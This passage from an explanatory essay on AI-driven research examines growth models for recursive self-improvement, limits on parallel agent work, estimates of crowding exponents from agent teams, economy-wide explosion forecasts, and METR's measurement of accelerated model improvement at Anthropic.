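where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.6, Fourie's benchmark value, ten times as much work produces only four times the output, because the leader has to spread the same attention over more projects. A tenfold increase in output takes 46 times as much work.

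AI has two opposite effects on the number of people in this laboratory. It makes research cheaper, so the leader takes on more of it, but it also does tasks that people used to do. Suppose AI does each task at a tenth of the human cost. When it can do half the tasks, the laboratory employs 2.2 times as many people as before, not counting the leader. Employment peaks at 6.5 times the original level, when AI does 93% of the tasks. If AI does all of them, only the leader is left. In fields where people must keep more than about 7% of the tasks, the model predicts that teams only grow as AI takes over the rest.

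Fourie looked for these effects in 36,186 preprints by 2,279 research leaders and found no detectable change in team size through 2025. This is a weak test of the model, because few researchers were using agents by then. In a survey from early 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists used coding agents regularly, and most of the growth had begun only in late December. Fourie's central forecast is that teams in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science will start to shrink around mid-2028 if adoption eventually becomes complete. Fourie also assumes that leaders' judgment stays fixed and human. If agents learn to choose good problems and recognise promising results, the leader's attention will no longer limit output.

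## What limits on parallel work mean for the pace of research

Once agents carry out AI research, their discoveries can increase the number of researchers, which a new proof or a better medicine does not do. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more agents, which can look for further improvements. People in the field call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. If each round takes less time than the last, they call it an *intelligence explosion*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the usual argument for expecting one, that past progress suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

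### When the loop accelerates

The growth equation gives an exact condition. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of agents is then proportional to A, so L = c·A, where c depends on the chips. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(λ+φ)

and a growth rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). Growth accelerates without any new hardware if

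λ + φ > 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as λ/(1−φ) > 1

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| φ | λ + φ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months |

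In the last row, all the doublings together would take less than eight years, no matter how many there were. Software can't improve without limit, so the equation must stop holding at some point, though perhaps only after many doublings.

We can infer only the ratio λ/(1−φ) from growth records. If software efficiency tripled while research effort doubled, the ratio would be log 3/log 2, or about 1.6, and the loop would accelerate. The semiconductor ratio of 5 is more than high enough for acceleration, while the economy-wide ratio of 1/3 is too low. Whether the loop would accelerate for AI software is disputed. Naam tentatively estimates that it has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs.

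The condition also assumes that agents supply everything research needs. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the computing power stays fixed, progress rises only with the number of agents raised to the power λ/2. With λ = 0.5, φ would then have to exceed 0.75 instead of 0.5.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell uses the example of a factory that makes robots to illustrate the limit on how much labour research can absorb at once. The factory's productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team. The engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

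Trammell calls such aids *parallelization technology*. The term covers anything that helps people or agents divide, coordinate and combine research, including Anthropic's software for running agent teams. In the model,

effective research = the smaller of (raw research effort) and (the effort that parallelization technology can put to use)

If a laboratory has a million agents but can usefully occupy only 10,000, it gains nothing from the other 990,000 until its methods improve. Trammell thinks that in the past there were usually fewer researchers than could usefully work in parallel, so this limit rarely mattered. It could matter a great deal if automation multiplies the number of researchers within a few years.

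The pace of research then depends on how fast the limit on useful parallel researchers rises. Suppose that each time AI technology doubles, the same chips can run four times as many researchers, but the next doubling takes twice as much work. The time for the next doubling, relative to the last, is the growth in work divided by the growth in useful researchers.

| Useful researchers multiply by | Time for the next doubling | Result |
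|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | half as long | explosion at full speed |
| 3 | two thirds as long | slower explosion |
| 2 | just as long | steady growth |
| 1.5 | a third longer | growth slows down |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In the first, parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, so the ceiling makes no difference. In the second, it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than technology itself. In the third, it improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth. Automation may still have raised the growth rate there, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

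Under the model, a historical ratio above 1 no longer means that the loop will explode on fixed chips, though a ratio below 1 still means that it will not.

Trammell argues that no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once, using the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and use the results of one round to guide the next.

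Trammell doesn't conclude that an explosion is unlikely. Replacing people with agents could raise the ceiling sharply, because new copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs. Agents may also become more intelligent, which helps even if their number stays the same, and they presumably won't leave to found a competitor, as human researchers do. But a large jump would happen only once, and the ceiling would have to keep rising afterward to sustain an explosion.

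Nobody has measured how fast the best team size rises as coordination software improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could see at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that point shifts with better coordination software. Wang and colleagues took a small step in this direction by comparing teams of 10 and 100, but they did not test the effect of better software on the best team size.

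The period must be fixed because a team that runs for longer also reaches harder problems. Even within a fixed period, a large team may use up the easy improvements sooner than a small one, so short trials would measure crowding best. The paper behind the essay adds a second approach, looking back at past improvements to the same program. If each improvement works just as well without the others, many agents could have found them at the same time. If each depends on earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

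The limit on parallel work applies to research but not to ordinary production, where a second identical factory is as useful as the first. Robots that build more robots could therefore make the economy grow faster and faster even if technology advanced at a steady pace.

### Ord's estimate from agent teams

In a post that Clark quotes, Ord estimates the crowding exponent, λ, for agents directly by comparing a team with a single agent. A team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total for the same performance, so each member used about half as many as the single agent. If N agents perform as well as one agent with N^λ times as many tokens as each of them has, then 4^λ · ½ ≈ 1, so λ ≈ 0.5.

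Ord also estimates that using ten times as many agents is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. This implies a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7, since 10^0.48 is about 3 and 10^0.70 is about 5. To reach the same performance as one agent, N agents need N^(−λ) times as long and N^(1−λ) times as many tokens in total.

| Agents | Time, λ = 0.5 | Tokens, λ = 0.5 | Time, λ = 0.7 | Tokens, λ = 0.7 |
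|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2 times | 38% | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 32% | 3.2 times | 20% | 2 times |
| 100 | 10% | 10 times | 4% | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 3% | 32 times | 0.8% | 8 times |

On this account, the main reason to use a team is to finish sooner, but larger teams need more total labour to do the same work. The table assumes that λ is the same at every team size. Wang and colleagues' teams of 100 did worse than ten separate teams of ten, which suggests that λ may fall as teams grow.

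Clark notes that the result resembles what economists have seen in groups of people, but the resemblance can only be loose because growth records do not separate λ for human researchers from φ. The previous section's figures for AI companies were lower (0.10 to 0.44 from Forethought's interviews and about 0.33 from OpenAI's experiments), and both describe laboratories that also need chips for experiments. If labour counts for half of progress, Ord's range falls to 0.25 to 0.35, which fits those figures well.

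Ord had hoped to find a lower λ for agents, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely. If people have a λ of 0.75 and φ is 0.5, the historical ratio is 1.5. If agents get in each other's way more and have a λ of 0.4, their ratio is 0.8 and the loop fades out. A λ of 0.5 gives a ratio of exactly 1, which is the threshold, and a λ of 0.7 gives 1.4. Ord's estimate leaves an explosion possible, but in this example it includes ratios both above and below the threshold.

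### Faster work and harder problems

Naam is much less impressed by similar evidence. In the October essay, Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but finds that they add little ability to solve harder ones, and that these gains may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing up those problems.

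To compare experiments with forecasts of an intelligence explosion, Naam rescales each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals 1, then extends the curves to a billion agents. Such curves can diverge widely. For example, if the output of N agents is N^0.5, going from one agent to a billion adds about 14,600 times as much as going from one to ten. If the output is the best score from N independent attempts, and scores follow a bell curve, going to a billion adds only about four times as much.

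But the first formula describes a rate of progress and the second describes a test score, and a score can rise slowly while the useful work that produces it grows quickly. Suppose one agent's score rises five points each time its tokens double. Using ten times as many tokens then adds 17 points. At λ = 0.5, ten agents score 8 points more than one agent, and a thousand score 25 more. Ord could fit a λ of 0.5 to these results, while Naam could object that 990 extra agents added only 17 points.

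They would really disagree if the team's score stopped rising at a level that a single agent could pass with more tokens. No fixed λ above zero can describe such a limit. Repeated attempts hit one on the KDA task, where a hundred separate agents stalled just below a score of 12, though teams of ten that shared results got past it.

Naam admits that experiments on large teams are scarce, and says it is an open question whether teams can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement might require. The essay's evidence also doesn't fully support its conclusion about the self-improvement loop. Agents can keep the loop going without solving the hardest problems themselves, as long as they produce a somewhat better model, which may then solve problems that no number of the old agents could. Noah Smith, who published the essay on the blog Noahpinion, similarly questions how much diminishing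 returns from teams matter while the underlying models keep improving.

### Two forecasts for the whole economy

Most models of the loop cover only AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

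Links between technologies can turn a fading feedback loop into a growing one. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads directly to a further 0.8% improvement. With this loop alone, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. But if the same 1% also improves chip design by 0.3%, and each 1% improvement in chip design improves software by 0.9%, software gains another 0.27%. The total is then 1.07%, so each round is larger than the last.

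Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity (unlimited growth in the model) within six years. Slow tasks don't change that result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also use a model that allows for an explosion, but their forecast is very different. In their model, every task is necessary, so the least productive ones, which they call *weak links*, limit total output. They first apply it to American history, in which machines' productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than people's. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private business would have had essentially no productivity growth through 2023, even though machines kept improving. Most of the benefit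 came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

When Jones and Tonetti continue this process into the future and let it speed up research too, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but slowly at first. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year over the first 20 years of the simulation, and about 0.4 over the first 40.

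The forecast covers three possible endings. Machines could eventually do everything, and income would become infinite in finite time. People could keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth would eventually fall to the slow rate at which people improve. Or the shares of income going to machines and to people could settle at stable levels. Output over the next 75 years is very similar in all three, so whether AI ever does the last few tasks has little effect on the forecast.

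The two papers differ mainly on how fast AI takes over tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their pace on decades of automation by tractors, industrial robots and office software, while Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has already automated software research completely. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, and they estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines performed at different dates. Their forecast dates from January 2026, before most of the year's advances, and faster automation would bring the acceleration forward. Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts from full automation, so it can't show how soon a company will reach that point.

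AI research could also speed up greatly while the wider economy hardly changes. Software research has fewer steps that depend on people or physical equipment than, say, building houses.

### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most direct measurement so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very unsure of that share.

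A doubling of overall progress implies a larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains:

1. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If the growth of training runs has not sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. If they used to provide half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they provided two thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
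2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate with labour alone takes 3², or nine times, as much labour. The whole range becomes 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour has to keep growing faster than before. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary increase at around ten times.

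Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to the range of 4 to 9. But the squaring in the second step assumes that labour has an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, the range would be 2.7 to 4.8, and with an exponent of a third, it would be 8 to 27.

The tenfold figure means that a researcher gets ten days' work done in one, as if they could think, read and type ten times faster. Cotra warns against picturing each researcher as a team of ten instead. By Ord's lower estimate, a company would need a hundred times the staff to match that speed-up by hiring, since 100^0.5 = 10. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it with any number of new hires.

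In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, made a lower estimate based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is as valuable as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the assumption about the value of each line is a strong one, since agents often write more code than a job needs.

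The test scores may instead reflect Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale training in reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but showed a similar one in late 2025. If agents had added a second doubling to the first, the best models in the industry should have sped up twice, but they did not.

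METR's own figures give this objection some support. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. It also accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it believes that AI explains most of it now, partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

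Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump in ability, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks this account fails once the company's internal models are included. Later scores could help show whether the cause is late adoption of a training method or a strengthening feedback loop. Anthropic's models should improve at a faster but constant rate in the first case, and at a rising rate in the second.

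Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, that wouldn't show that an explosion is coming. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings reveal about each. In the first stage, better models supply more research labour. This link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because about two years of progress at the old rate produced so much extra labour.

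Second, the extra labour has to increase total research effort even though chips for experiments are scarce. A doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that labour barely helps, but it doesn't test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that scarce chips will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in training runs larger than any so far, and no amount of labour on today's chips would find them.

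Third, more research effort has to produce better models. If AI, hiring and chips did not cause the recent speed-up, then the same amount of effort must now produce more progress. Doubts about AI's role therefore weaken the case for the first stage of the loop but strengthen the case for the third. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but does not settle the question.

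OpenAI's data raise a similar question about cause. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 of the company's models, beginning with GPT-3.5. It compares their log-perplexity on text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

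gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't need faster research. OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended the delay as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then also use computing power that had built up in the meantime.

At the new rate, log-perplexity falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years at the old rate, so a two-year backlog at the old rate would not explain the drop by itself. But the old rate includes the stalled years and probably understates how fast OpenAI's methods were improving. If a backlog and unused chips caused most of the drop, progress should slow once OpenAI has used them up.
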